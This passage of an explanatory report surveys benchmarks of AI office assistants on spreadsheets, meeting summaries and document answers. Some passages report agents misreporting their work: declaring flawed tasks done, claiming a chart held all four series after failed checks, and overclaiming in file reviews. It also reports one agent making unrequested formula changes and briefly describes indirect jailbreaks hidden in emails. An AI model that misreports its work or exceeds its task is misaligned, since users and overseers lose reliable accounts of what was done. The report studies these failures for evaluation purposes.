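Studies outside office work give more reasons for caution about automated judges. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test on Brazilian university entrance questions, the judge's most common mistake was to mark a criterion as met when the human graders had not. If judges of office work are lenient in the same way, their scores are too high. Judges of office assistants also grade almost only AI-written answers, and *BenGER* (2026), on German legal reasoning, found that a judge could stand in for an expert on answers written by people but not on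 answers written by AI.

How accurate an LLM judge appears also depends on whose opinion counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

Scores also depend on which model acts as the judge. Claude Opus 4.6's charts in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* scored 62.5% with one judge and 71.1% with another, although the ranking of the eight models stayed largely the same. Model judges are therefore more useful for comparing two versions than for estimating how often either one is wrong. Google Cloud advises developers to test their judge on examples that people have already rated.

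### Checking a summary claim by claim

To check a summary, graders can split it into claims, look for each one in the source and count those that the source doesn't support. They then count omissions, using their own list of key points from the source.

Suppose the notes of a meeting contain four key points. The team approved €40,000 for travel in 2027, trips over €2,000 need Ben's approval, Ben will send out a new form by 12 March, and the old form expires on 31 March. The assistant's summary makes three claims:

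| Claim in the summary | What the notes contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team approved €40,000 for travel in 2027 | The same amount and year | Supported |
| Ben will send out a new form by 21 March | 12 March | Unsupported |
| The finance director has signed off the budget | Nothing about a sign-off | Unsupported |

Two of the three claims are unsupported, a rate of 67%. The summary also leaves out two of the four key points, the €2,000 rule and the expiry of the old form. If the assistant had written only the first sentence, the summary would have had no unsupported claims but would have left out three key points. A developer who tracked only unsupported claims could improve the score by making summaries shorter and less informative.

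A faithful summary of last year's notes would also pass this check.

Developers usually automate the matching. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used a small language model to score 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials. The model estimated the probability that the trial record implied each sentence, and a summary's score was the share of its sentences above 50%. Scoring whole sentences is quicker than splitting them into claims, but it can't score a correct budget and a wrong date separately when they appear in the same sentence.

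In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. The best model's verdicts differed from the person's labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest model's differed on up to 29%. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

Even a 10% error rate in the judge distorts the result when most claims are supported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge misclassifies 10% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones. It flags 45 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, 140 in all. The developer would report that 14% of claims are unsupported when the true rate is 5%, and about two-thirds of the flagged claims would be supported.

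### Trying to provoke failures

In adversarial testing, testers try to make the assistant misbehave. Microsoft tests Microsoft 365 Copilot with prompts meant to draw out hateful or violent content or protected material, and with jailbreaks, attempts to bypass its safeguards. In an indirect jailbreak, the instruction is in something the assistant reads, such as an email, and the user may never see it.

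Experts also do red teaming, in which they look for weaknesses by acting as both ordinary and hostile users. Microsoft distinguishes this from systematic measurement because red teaming shows that a failure is possible, not how common it is. In its November transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft (2026) says it uses red teaming to come up with new evaluations, has people score the first results, and then has a language model do the scoring so that it can repeat the test when the product changes.

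Most of these tests look for harmful content. A SUMIF formula that ignores the year would pass all of them.

### Testing on real use

A test set can also be out of date. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, explain that this is hard to notice at Microsoft because privacy rules generally stop developers from reading what users type. A language model inside the protected system instead labels each request on 21 features, such as its purpose, tone and length, and only the labels leave the system. The developers then generate artificial requests with the same mix of labels.

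Levit and colleagues compared their old, hand-made Excel test set with a week of real use in April 2026. The match scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical), while a new set of artificial requests scored about 0.9. A model judge rated the Excel agent's accuracy at 3.71 out of 5 on the new set, compared with 4.29 on the old one. The old tests had probably made the agent look better than it was, although the new requests were still imitations of real ones.

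User ratings can help developers find a specific fault. In 2,346 rated questions about Excel files, users seemed less satisfied when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or formatting, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. The developers then found that the version of the workbook Copilot passed to the model left out information such as formulas and the state of filters to save space.

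They put this information back and retried five failed cases of each kind. Three formula cases now succeeded, along with two filter cases, two formatting cases and one chart case. All these cases had already failed, so the retest couldn't show whether the change had spoiled any good answers. A few might also have succeeded on a second try without the change, because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

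A controlled comparison avoids both problems. The developer randomly assigns users to the old or new version during the same weeks and can then attribute a clear difference in results to the version, but still has to choose which result to compare.

Convincing errors can raise an assistant's acceptance rate and thumbs-up ratings. Suppose version A makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them obviously wrong. Version B also makes 100, but 20 are wrong, 5 obviously and 15 in ways that look right. If users accept everything that isn't obviously wrong, they accept 90 suggestions from A and 95 from B, even though B makes twice as many errors.

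| | Right | Obviously wrong | Wrong but convincing | Accepted | Errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Version B | 80 | 5 | 15 | 95% | 15 |

Version B has the higher acceptance rate even though it makes twice as many errors. It would probably get more thumbs-up ratings too, because users rate an answer when they see it and may discover the mistake weeks later or never. If the developer then tunes the assistant for higher acceptance, making errors harder to spot will raise the acceptance rate as much as removing them.

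Ratings also depend on what people ask for. Levit and colleagues found that requests for summaries received more approval than average, while requests worded with frustration received less. The average rating could therefore rise in a month with more summary requests, even if the product had not changed.

To correct for this, a developer could have someone check a random sample of accepted suggestions against the users' files, which would require access to private material. Google does tell personal users of Workspace Experiments, its programme for trying new features, that human reviewers may read and rate their data. But a reviewer who sees only the request and the reply can be fooled by the same convincing error as the user.

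### What the companies publish

Microsoft's main public account of how it tests Microsoft 365 Copilot is the product's application card, which replaced its transparency note in February 2026. According to Microsoft, the offline test sets include factual questions, summaries, tasks that draw on several documents and typical business scenarios. AI models score how well sources support the answers, how good the responses are and whether the citations are relevant. Poor results include unsupported claims and answers that change when the user rewords the request.

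The card doesn't give any scores, the size of the test sets, the judges' agreement with people or an error rate for any feature, so a customer can't find out whether Copilot's email summaries are more reliable than its formulas. It warns that users may accept wrong output because mistakes are hard to detect, but lists no test of how often this happens. Microsoft broadly defines good performance as the application "performs as users expect", and a wrong total that looks right could meet that definition. The consumer note uses the same definition and has no error rates either.

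An outside assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot provides little evidence about its accuracy. Bell (2025) reports in *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* that the accounting firm EY assessed Copilot against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI risk, and that Copilot was certified in March 2025. Bell says Microsoft monitors accuracy in live use but gives no figures. The certificate is evidence that Microsoft has a process for managing risk, but a product can still make many mistakes even when the company's process is good.

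Google announced that Gemini in Sheets had a 70.48% success rate on the full SpreadsheetBench, an earlier public benchmark of 912 tasks drawn largely from online forums. Google (2026) repeated the figure in an April product notice. The figure is more informative than a description of methods because others can run the same benchmark. But Google gave no breakdown by feature or type of error, so users can't tell which requests make up the roughly 30% that failed.

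Other documents cover the models rather than the office programs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reports the model's benchmark results but refers readers to the card for an older model, the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), for its known limitations. Microsoft points readers to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card for the limits of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's *GDPval* compares the work of models with that of human experts. None of these tests can show whether an assistant embedded in an office program will find the right version of a file or write to the right cell.

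Testing the finished products takes more labour. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* also tested four spreadsheet assistants, including ChatGPT for Excel and Claude for Excel. Its test program couldn't operate these products, so people ran them by hand on 30 of the 321 tasks.

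## How accurate are assistants on spreadsheets and other office files?

The best AI agents now make very few mistakes on short, clearly described office tasks. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on its 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Some of the same models still fail most tasks involving large business workbooks. GPT-6 Astra leads an October test of building financial models from scratch, but passes only 16% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully answered 30.3% of the questions that professionals asked about existing workbooks.

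### Short tasks with clear instructions

Each task in the Artificial Analysis test consists of a short brief and the files to edit. An illustrative task is to fill in the June total in cell C5 of a list of supplies and save the file. The agent sees only screenshots and works by clicking and typing. The grading program checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. It gives partial credit, so 98% is the average share of points earned, and the share of perfect files may be lower.

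Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that required them to follow a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks and averaged 98% over all 52, so it must have earned about half the points on those two.

Artificial Analysis also examined why seven of the models lost points. Misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's losses, while five models, including Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. When the top models edited the same files with code, they scored 2 to 3 points higher at a half to a third of the cost. Assistants inside office programs can usually read a file's contents directly, so the results with code are probably a better guide to how those assistants would do on tasks this simple.

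Trying again had limited benefit. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

### Large business workbooks

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, published in June 2026, is much harder. Its workbooks average 11.8 sheets. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, completed 112 of the 321 tasks (34.89%). It did worst at debugging, where researchers had planted errors in 100 workbooks averaging 21 sheets and didn't tell the model what or where the errors were. It completely repaired 12 of them.

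The overall score slightly overstates the accuracy of charts, because a chart counts as correct if it meets more than 70% of the items on its checklist, according to the *SpreadsheetBench* website by Ma, Zhang and colleagues. All eight models did better on the format of their charts than on the data. Opus 4.6 scored 82.0 for format and 72.7 for data, while the weakest model scored 64.7 for format and 31.4 for data. A chart's neat appearance is therefore poor evidence that its numbers are right.

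People ran four spreadsheet assistants by hand on 30 tasks, ten each in financial modelling, debugging and charts. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%. None of the four products outperformed the models that the researchers ran in their own software. One more success would raise a product's score by about three points, so the sample is too small to rank the products reliably.

All these models are several generations old. The project's leaderboard still listed the same eight models in June, and the newer results come from vendors. For example, *Why Kimi K3’s Launch-Week Scores Need a Portability Audit* notes that Moonshot's table puts its Kimi K3 model within 0.1 point of Claude Fable 5. But Moonshot ran a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software, so the table doesn't compare the models on equal terms.

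In *MBABench-2.0*, an independent test of newer AI models, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had about 20 agents build 101 financial models from scratch. The longest would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. An agent passes a task if every final answer is right and the workbook breaks only a few of up to 125 other rules, such as keeping assumptions in one place. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had the highest pass rate, at 16%. The true rate may be lower, because the AI model that judged the workbooks missed about 11% of the faults that human experts found.

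Agents did better when judged only on their numbers. The most accurate agent got every answer right 59% of the time on tasks of medium difficulty and above, and 45% of the time on the hardest tasks. One task required a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, a valuation and the answers to 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task because the financial model it built had fixed dates and broke when key inputs changed substantially.

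*GDP.xlsx* tests whether agents can find things in workbooks that other people made. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon gave a fully correct answer in 38.3% of attempts, the best result among 20 model configurations. The median was 19.3%.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Models tested in | Work | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | Short edits in Excel, Word and PowerPoint | Average share of points | 98% |
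| Poeltl and colleagues | Autumn 2026 | Financial models built from scratch | Tasks with every answer right and few broken rules | 16% |
| *GDP.xlsx* | September 2026 | Questions about existing workbooks | Attempts that meet every criterion | 38.3% |
| *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* | March 2026 | Completing, repairing and charting business workbooks | Tasks fully right, except for charts | 34.89% |

The tests differ in how long the tasks are, how much the agent has to work out for itself, and how strictly the graders mark. The age of the models explains little of the variation in scores, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score 98% on the first test but do badly on another.

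Agents do worse on longer and more complex tasks. On *MBABench*, the predecessor of the test by Poeltl and colleagues, the best agents averaged 92.4 out of 100 for quality on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones. In a long spreadsheet, an early mistake can also affect more of the later calculations. In the task with daily accounts, if the agent forgot to deduct a $100 expense from cash, the balance would be wrong on every later day.

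Vague requests also make spreadsheet tasks harder. In *GDP.xlsx*, 58 of the 70 requests never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent has to find the right place. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 test of spreadsheet creation, found that scores fell steadily as requests became more abstract. But ambiguity can't explain most of the failures in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, because its instructions average 429 words and the expert review removed ambiguous tasks. Only the debugging tasks deliberately leave out where to look.

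Strict grading accounts for much of the remaining difference. Opus 4.6 got 77.20% of the cells right in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, which would look respectable beside other partial-credit scores. The lenient score is more useful for someone who wants a first draft of a budget and can fix a few wrong cells, while the strict score is more useful for someone who sends the workbook straight to a client and needs every cell to be right.

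The software around the model also affects the results. Poeltl and colleagues ran the same models in chat products, coding agents and Excel add-ins. The share of tasks with correct numbers was much the same across the commercial products, but the pass rates varied widely. Workbooks from the add-ins were harder to check than those the same models made in the chat products, because they often lacked named inputs, sources for assumptions and notes on the formulas. *MBABench* had found a similar weakness in Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel, which both tended to enter fixed values, usually correct ones, where a formula belonged. In one case Claude for Excel built an entire spreadsheet model from fixed values, so the results would not have updated if a user changed an assumption.

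These scores don't measure how often assistants make errors in everyday office work, because the tasks are not a random sample of what people ask assistants to do. A typical user might ask for ten simple edits for every financial model.

### Progress since 2025

The first SpreadsheetBench has 912 questions from forums and tests each solution on several workbooks to see whether it works with other data. In 2025 Microsoft reported that Excel's Agent Mode scored 57.2%. In June 2026 Google had the top score on the full set, 70.48%.

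Vendors have since reported accuracy above 90% on a checked subset of 400 questions. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports 91.25% for GRID's agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* counts 370 correct answers, 19 debatable ones and 11 wrong ones. The smaller set may be easier, and both companies were describing their own products, so these figures don't necessarily continue the rise from 57% to 70%. If GPT for Work classified its errors fairly, most of the points it missed were on questions with more than one reasonable answer.

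ICAEW's *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025) describes a broader set of tests that Simon Thorne of Cardiff Metropolitan University ran that year. The best models got about two-thirds of the tasks right, and Microsoft's Copilot beat only one other model. Thorne planted errors in a simple profit and loss statement, and even the models that noticed some of them missed others. They missed most of the errors in a harder sheet that classified triangles by side length.

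One of Thorne's tests also shows how an old benchmark can overstate a new model's ability. The models could now solve a logic puzzle that Thorne had published in an earlier study, but they failed when Thorne changed the names and setting and kept the logic the same. Thorne concluded that the original puzzle was probably in their training data.

*GDP.xlsx* offers better evidence of recent progress because it tested old and new models on the same questions, most of which are secret. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came third in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*. Today's best models would therefore probably score above 34.89% on *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, but results from a different benchmark can't show how far above.

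### Wrong cells cluster in some files

The 97 template tasks in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* use the simplest spreadsheets in the test, with about 66 cells to change in each. Opus 4.6 got 91.97% of those cells right. It made no mistakes in 52.58% of the workbooks, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if errors were independent (0.9197⁶⁶), so the errors are concentrated in some of the workbooks, as they are in the financial models.

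Simple arithmetic shows how concentrated they are. Because the fully correct files contain no wrong cells, the failed files contain all of them:

share of cells wrong in failed files = share of cells wrong overall ÷ share of tasks failed

For the templates, this is 8.03% ÷ 47.42%, or about 17%.

| Type of task | Cells to change, on average | Cells right | Tasks fully right | Cells wrong in failed files |
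|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 66 | 91.97% | 52.58% | 17% |
| Financial models | 1,165 | 89.69% | 34.00% | 16% |
| Debugging | 657 | 50.38% | 12.00% | 56% |

Because errors cluster in certain files, a few random checks will probably find one in a failed template with an average number of errors, which is about 11 wrong cells out of 66. But some failed files contain far fewer errors, and those files are easy to miss.

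| Wrong cells among 66 | Chance of finding one by checking 5 | Chance of finding one by checking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 21% | 39% |
| 11 | 61% | 86% |

A template from Opus 4.6 has about a 47% chance of containing an error. After a user checks ten random cells and finds no errors, that chance would fall to about 11% if every failed file had 11 wrong cells, but only to about 43% if every failed file had one.

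A user who checks every cell in one template and finds no mistakes also learns little about the next file, because about half of templates are perfect. It is safer to check a few cells in every file, and the whole file after finding one mistake.

Users can also cover more of a workbook by checking one cell in each row or block of similar formulas than by checking the same number of cells at random. In one task, Opus 4.6 had to calculate a company's ratio of debt to equity for every period. It copied the numerator of a neighbouring formula, which included short-term borrowing, but the workbook's answer used only long-term borrowing. One ratio came out as 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. Although 88% of the cells in the task were right, checking a single cell in that row would have exposed the mistake.

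### Where the errors come from

*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* sorted Opus 4.6's failures by main cause. The most common causes were changing the wrong cells and looking at too little of the workbook before editing it. An AI tool did the sorting, but the individual cases show what each cause looks like in practice.

In one case, Opus 4.6 was asked to fill six groups of empty cells in a spreadsheet model of a bank. It wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as equity divided by the number of shares. The definitions were sensible, but many of the cell references pointed to the wrong rows, and only 3 of 73 cells were right. Some of the new entries also broke existing formulas that had relied on those cells being empty.

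In another case, the agent had to correct the font colours in a company valuation, where blue marked typed-in numbers and black marked calculations. It correctly recognised the colour rules, but then began a general audit that nobody had asked for, making 13 changes, mostly to formulas, and skipping the colour corrections. In cell C90, it changed −0.3 to 0.3 when it should only have turned the number blue. A user who checked only the colours could easily have missed this, so it also helps to compare the cells that should have stayed the same.

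An agent can find an error and still not fix it. In a 13-sheet workbook modeling a car-repair company, Opus 4.6 identified all three places where an amount was counted twice. It fixed two but left the third, which it wrongly treated as one of several uncertain cases. One figure that depended on the third therefore remained at 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.

Errors that display a message were among the hardest to repair. When cells showed messages such as #REF!, which means a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists, the best model corrected only 22.3% of the affected cells. The message appears where the calculation failed, but the cause may be several sheets away. By comparison, Opus 4.6 corrected 86.6% of the affected cells when the planted mistake was a wrong plus or minus sign.

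The newer models in *GDP.xlsx* also miss information that is in the file. One task was to list tenancies with a discount about to end or a break clause that someone could use. Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but left out three that were on a separate tab of break clauses. A filter had hidden one of those three. In another workbook, GPT-6 Astra found three of the eight codes for housebound patients.

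Every item in both answers was true, so checking the items against the workbook would have revealed no errors. To find what was missing, the user would have had to do most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

Some information in spreadsheets is outside the cells. One task was to find the location and number of an electrical cabinet that was labelled only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet from a list.

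As models get better at building workbooks, misunderstandings make up a larger share of their errors. Poeltl and colleagues looked at every attempt with a wrong final answer:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing two profit figures that include different kinds of income |
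| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

Misread instructions and poor judgment caused 85% of the failures of the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% for the weaker agents. In the task with daily accounts, the question asked how much cash the change in a company's share capital brought in. The answer was 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the share capital itself, 933.6 million. Users have to reread the question to catch this kind of error, because checking the formula would only show that it correctly calculates something they didn't ask for.

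Some spreadsheet features remain difficult for almost every model. In the paper *Back to the Future*, none of the six models tested scored above 10% on pivot tables, the summary tables that Excel users build by dragging fields into rows and columns.

### When the assistant reports that it has finished

Agents usually end a task with a short message about what they did. In the Artificial Analysis test, agents reported 349 of the 400 flawed attempts (87%) as done without mentioning any limitations. The 400 exclude attempts that received full marks, so 87% is not the share of all completion reports that were wrong.

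Many of these reports are probably honest, because nothing in the agent's work had revealed the error, as when an agent misreads a 3 as an 8. Other reports contradict what the agent has just seen. In one chart task in *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2*, Opus 4.6 tried three times to confirm that its chart contained all four data series. Every attempt failed, and one search of the file found no matching charts. The agent still stated that the file confirmed all four series. The chart met 3 of its 23 criteria.

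An agent can also overlook information in a file and then say the file doesn't contain it. A user in *GDP.xlsx* asked which products were ready. The answer depended partly on who was handling a pending certification. GPT-6 Astra recommended two products and said the workbook didn't identify who was responsible, but another tab did. That tab also showed that only one of the products was cleared.

Studies of agents in other kinds of work have found the same problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents assigned to review sets of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. In runs with a false claim, agents were also more likely to miss planted defects than in runs where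 they opened every file.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined false statements by coding agents and found that 69.3% of them overstated how much the agent had achieved. In one case, a user asked an agent to replace text boxes with drop-down menus. The agent changed one form, tested that the program still built, and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used text boxes. The build test passed, but it didn't check whether the text boxes had been replaced.

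Spreadsheets can hide the same problem in their own error checks. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks in which a summary cell showed "OK" although some of the checks behind it were broken. In one of them, the agent Grok 4.6 had written:

=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")

The formula counts the cells that show "FAIL" and reports "OK" if there are none. A check that breaks shows an error such as #VALUE!, which the formula doesn't count. If all 24 cells contain checks that should show "OK", requiring 24 cells to show "OK" would catch both failed and broken checks.

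## How accurate are their summaries, drafts and answers?

Leading models answer most questions about a meeting correctly, but they struggle to produce longer work that an employer would accept unchanged. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 5.2% of GPT-5.2-chat's answers to questions chosen to be difficult. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65% of the requirements on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both tests used models directly, so neither score applies to Copilot in Teams or Gemini in Docs. Microsoft's application card gives no error rates.

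### Five kinds of error

Suppose a team is choosing a supplier, and an assistant summarises the discussion or answers a question about it. It can go wrong in at least five ways:

| Error | What the source contains | What the assistant writes | How to find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The team chose the supplier, and nobody gave a reason | "The team chose the supplier because it was cheapest" | Search the whole source for a reason |
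| Omission | The team chose the supplier on condition that the lawyers approve the contract | "The team chose the supplier" | Read the whole source |
| Wrong attribution | Priya offered to call the supplier | "Tom will call the supplier" | Find the passage |
| Overgeneralisation | Two of five deliveries to the Leeds office came late | "The supplier delivers late" | Find the passage |
| Outdated document | The March price list gives €12, and the June list gives €14 | "The price is €12" | Look for a newer file |

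All five sentences read normally. Readers can sometimes suspect an error from the text alone, for example when a summary contradicts itself or makes a sweeping claim without a number or date. But a summary with no such signs can still be wrong. People who missed the meeting need the summary most, but they can't check it against memory as attendees can.

Some errors in a meeting summary take much longer to check than others. A reader can confirm who offered to call the supplier by finding one passage. If price is an invented reason, the reader has to go through the whole meeting to make sure nobody mentioned it. If a point is left out, the summary has no sentence for the reader to check.

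Even a user who checks carefully may not notice that the price is outdated. If the assistant links to the March list, a user who follows the link will find €12 there and feel more confident in the wrong answer.

### Meetings

Khairy and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, used 20 transcripts of product design meetings, academic research meetings and parliamentary sessions. An AI system wrote questions that a participant might ask, focusing on the kinds that had already produced failures. An AI model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

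| Model | Product design | Research | Parliament | All 20 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 7.0% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 12.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.2% | 18.3% | 9.5% | 15.3% |

These rates probably overstate how often everyday questions fail, because the system was searching for failures. In a comparison on five transcripts, it found failures in 7.1% of answers, but in only 2.9% when it chose question types at random. The lower figure is probably closer to ordinary use, although real participants didn't write those questions either. GPT-5.2-chat is also several versions behind OpenAI's newest models, which may do better.

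GPT-5.2-chat failed about twice as often on the informal design meetings as on the parliamentary sessions, where people speak in turn. But its rate of serious failures, those with a score of 2 or less, was nearly the same, at roughly 1.5% of its answers on design meetings and 1.4% on parliamentary sessions. Serious failures made up 22% of its failures on design meetings and 41% on parliamentary sessions.

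The most common fault across the three models was overconfident paraphrase, which made up 27.3% of failures. For example, an assistant might turn "we could probably ship in May" into "the team will ship in May". Unjustified claims about quantity made up 16.9% of failures, and naming the wrong speaker made up 16.0%. Weaker models named the wrong speaker more often, while GPT-5.2-chat's characteristic fault was inventing action items. The person named in an invented item may well notice the error, but a manager using the list to follow up on tasks probably won't.

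When the judge scored only faithfulness, the system found failures in 5.2% of answers instead of 7.1%, because true answers that left out something important passed.

Checking an answer with a second model is only a partial safeguard. Khairy and colleagues gave the two weaker GPT models the questions that GPT-5.2-chat had failed, and those models also failed 51% to 54% of them. Of the study's 1,047 failures, 124 involved questions that all five models in a wider comparison, including models from DeepSeek and Meta, got wrong.

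The judge, GPT-5.2, was fairly reliable but belonged to the same family as the best model in the test. On 90 separate answers, 85% of those it flagged were faulty, and it flagged 81% of the faulty ones. Whether an answer counted as faulty depended on ratings from another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers then audited those ratings. Two-thirds of the 90 answers were weak or deliberately damaged, whereas most answers in the main test were good, so false alarms probably made up a larger share of the flags there.

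Whole summaries are harder to score than answers to single questions. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) scored whole summaries for Cisco's Webex, using software that mirrors how the product writes them. In its April test of 56 city council and private meetings, GPT-5.4 did best, with 0.745 out of 1 for accuracy. It scored 0.852 for completeness and 0.875 for coverage, which both measure how much important content a summary keeps.

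Two model judges scored accuracy by comparing each summary with a reference record of the meeting, most of which AI models had also written. They marked down claims that the record didn't support, including true details it left out, so an accuracy of 0.745 doesn't mean that a quarter of the statements were false.

In an earlier run on 58 White House press briefings, GPT-5.1's summaries scored only 0.420 for accuracy, but they scored 0.986 when a different judge compared each summary with the reference as a whole. Across all the models, the judges most often flagged details in the briefing summaries that the reference didn't support (4,379 cases), followed by fabricated facts (2,600). Zhong and colleagues left the briefings out of the later test because they hadn't resolved the mismatch in detail between the references and the summaries. The summaries' true accuracy probably lies somewhere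 between the two scores, a range too wide to help a customer.

Older automatic measures of summary quality can miss the errors that matter most in a meeting summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested two common measures, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, on summaries of a toy debate. Both scores fell more for paraphrasing than for leaving out a speaker or crediting the wrong one. A summary that credits a remark to the wrong speaker still contains nearly all the right words.

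AI models used to judge summaries also miss some errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of errors in conversation summaries, GPT-5 was good at detecting distorted viewpoints but only moderately good at detecting statements attributed to the wrong speaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected wrong speakers well but did worse on several other errors.

Some mistakes occur before the model starts to write, when speech recognition turns the recording into text. In 30 days of quality data from 2,178 Webex meetings, Zhong and colleagues identified 254 transcripts, about 12%, that combined low quality with high noise. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a language model can compensate for some errors in the words and speaker labels. But if the transcript attributes Priya's offer to Tom, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake. Checking the summary against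 the transcript won't reveal the error, so the reader would have to check the recording.

In an early test in 2023, Microsoft asked 60 employees to write an email summarising a 35-minute recorded meeting, some with Copilot in Teams and some without. Those with Copilot took about 11 minutes and included 11 of 15 relevant details, while those without it took about 43 minutes and included 12. The score did not account for false statements. The test also measured emails people wrote with Copilot's help, not Copilot's own recaps, and the product has changed too much since then for the result to be a guide to its recaps today.

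### Emails and documents

A document summary can keep the main finding but drop the words that limit it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of research papers and abstracts. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if it dropped a limit on who or what the  conclusion applied to, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

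In one case, the original reported that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a particular group of young people. Llama 3.3's summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. For three of the four newer models that they tested this way, it made the problem worse:

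| Model | Overgeneralised summaries after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Each figure is a share of 100 summaries of medical abstracts. Some of these summaries would not mislead a reader, because changing "reduced" to "reduces" is often harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original abstracts made the broader claims, not whether those claims were true.

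A comparison with human writers makes it less likely that the result is just a product of the definition. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from three of the models with those experts had written for a medical journal's news service. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Odds are the share of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the share without one, so this doesn't mean that broad conclusions were nearly five times as common. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the AI summaries would have.

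The study's percentages may not apply to current models, because the ones it tested date from March 2025 or earlier. But the newer models in the study mostly overgeneralised more than the older ones, so the problem hasn't necessarily disappeared. The study also didn't cover business documents, where a summary might drop limits such as "in the pilot" or "if the board agrees".

Email threads are also hard to summarize because a later reply can overturn an earlier one. If a client accepts a date on Monday but withdraws on Wednesday, a summary may report only the acceptance. The meeting and research-paper tests don't measure this error, so their scores are weak evidence about summaries in Outlook or Gmail.

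### Answers from a company's files

When someone asks a question about a company's files, the assistant first has to find the right document among many similar ones. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* to test this. They generated about 500,000 documents for an imaginary software company, mostly chat messages and emails, and wrote 500 questions about them. They also misfiled some documents and made near-copies of others with a few facts changed.

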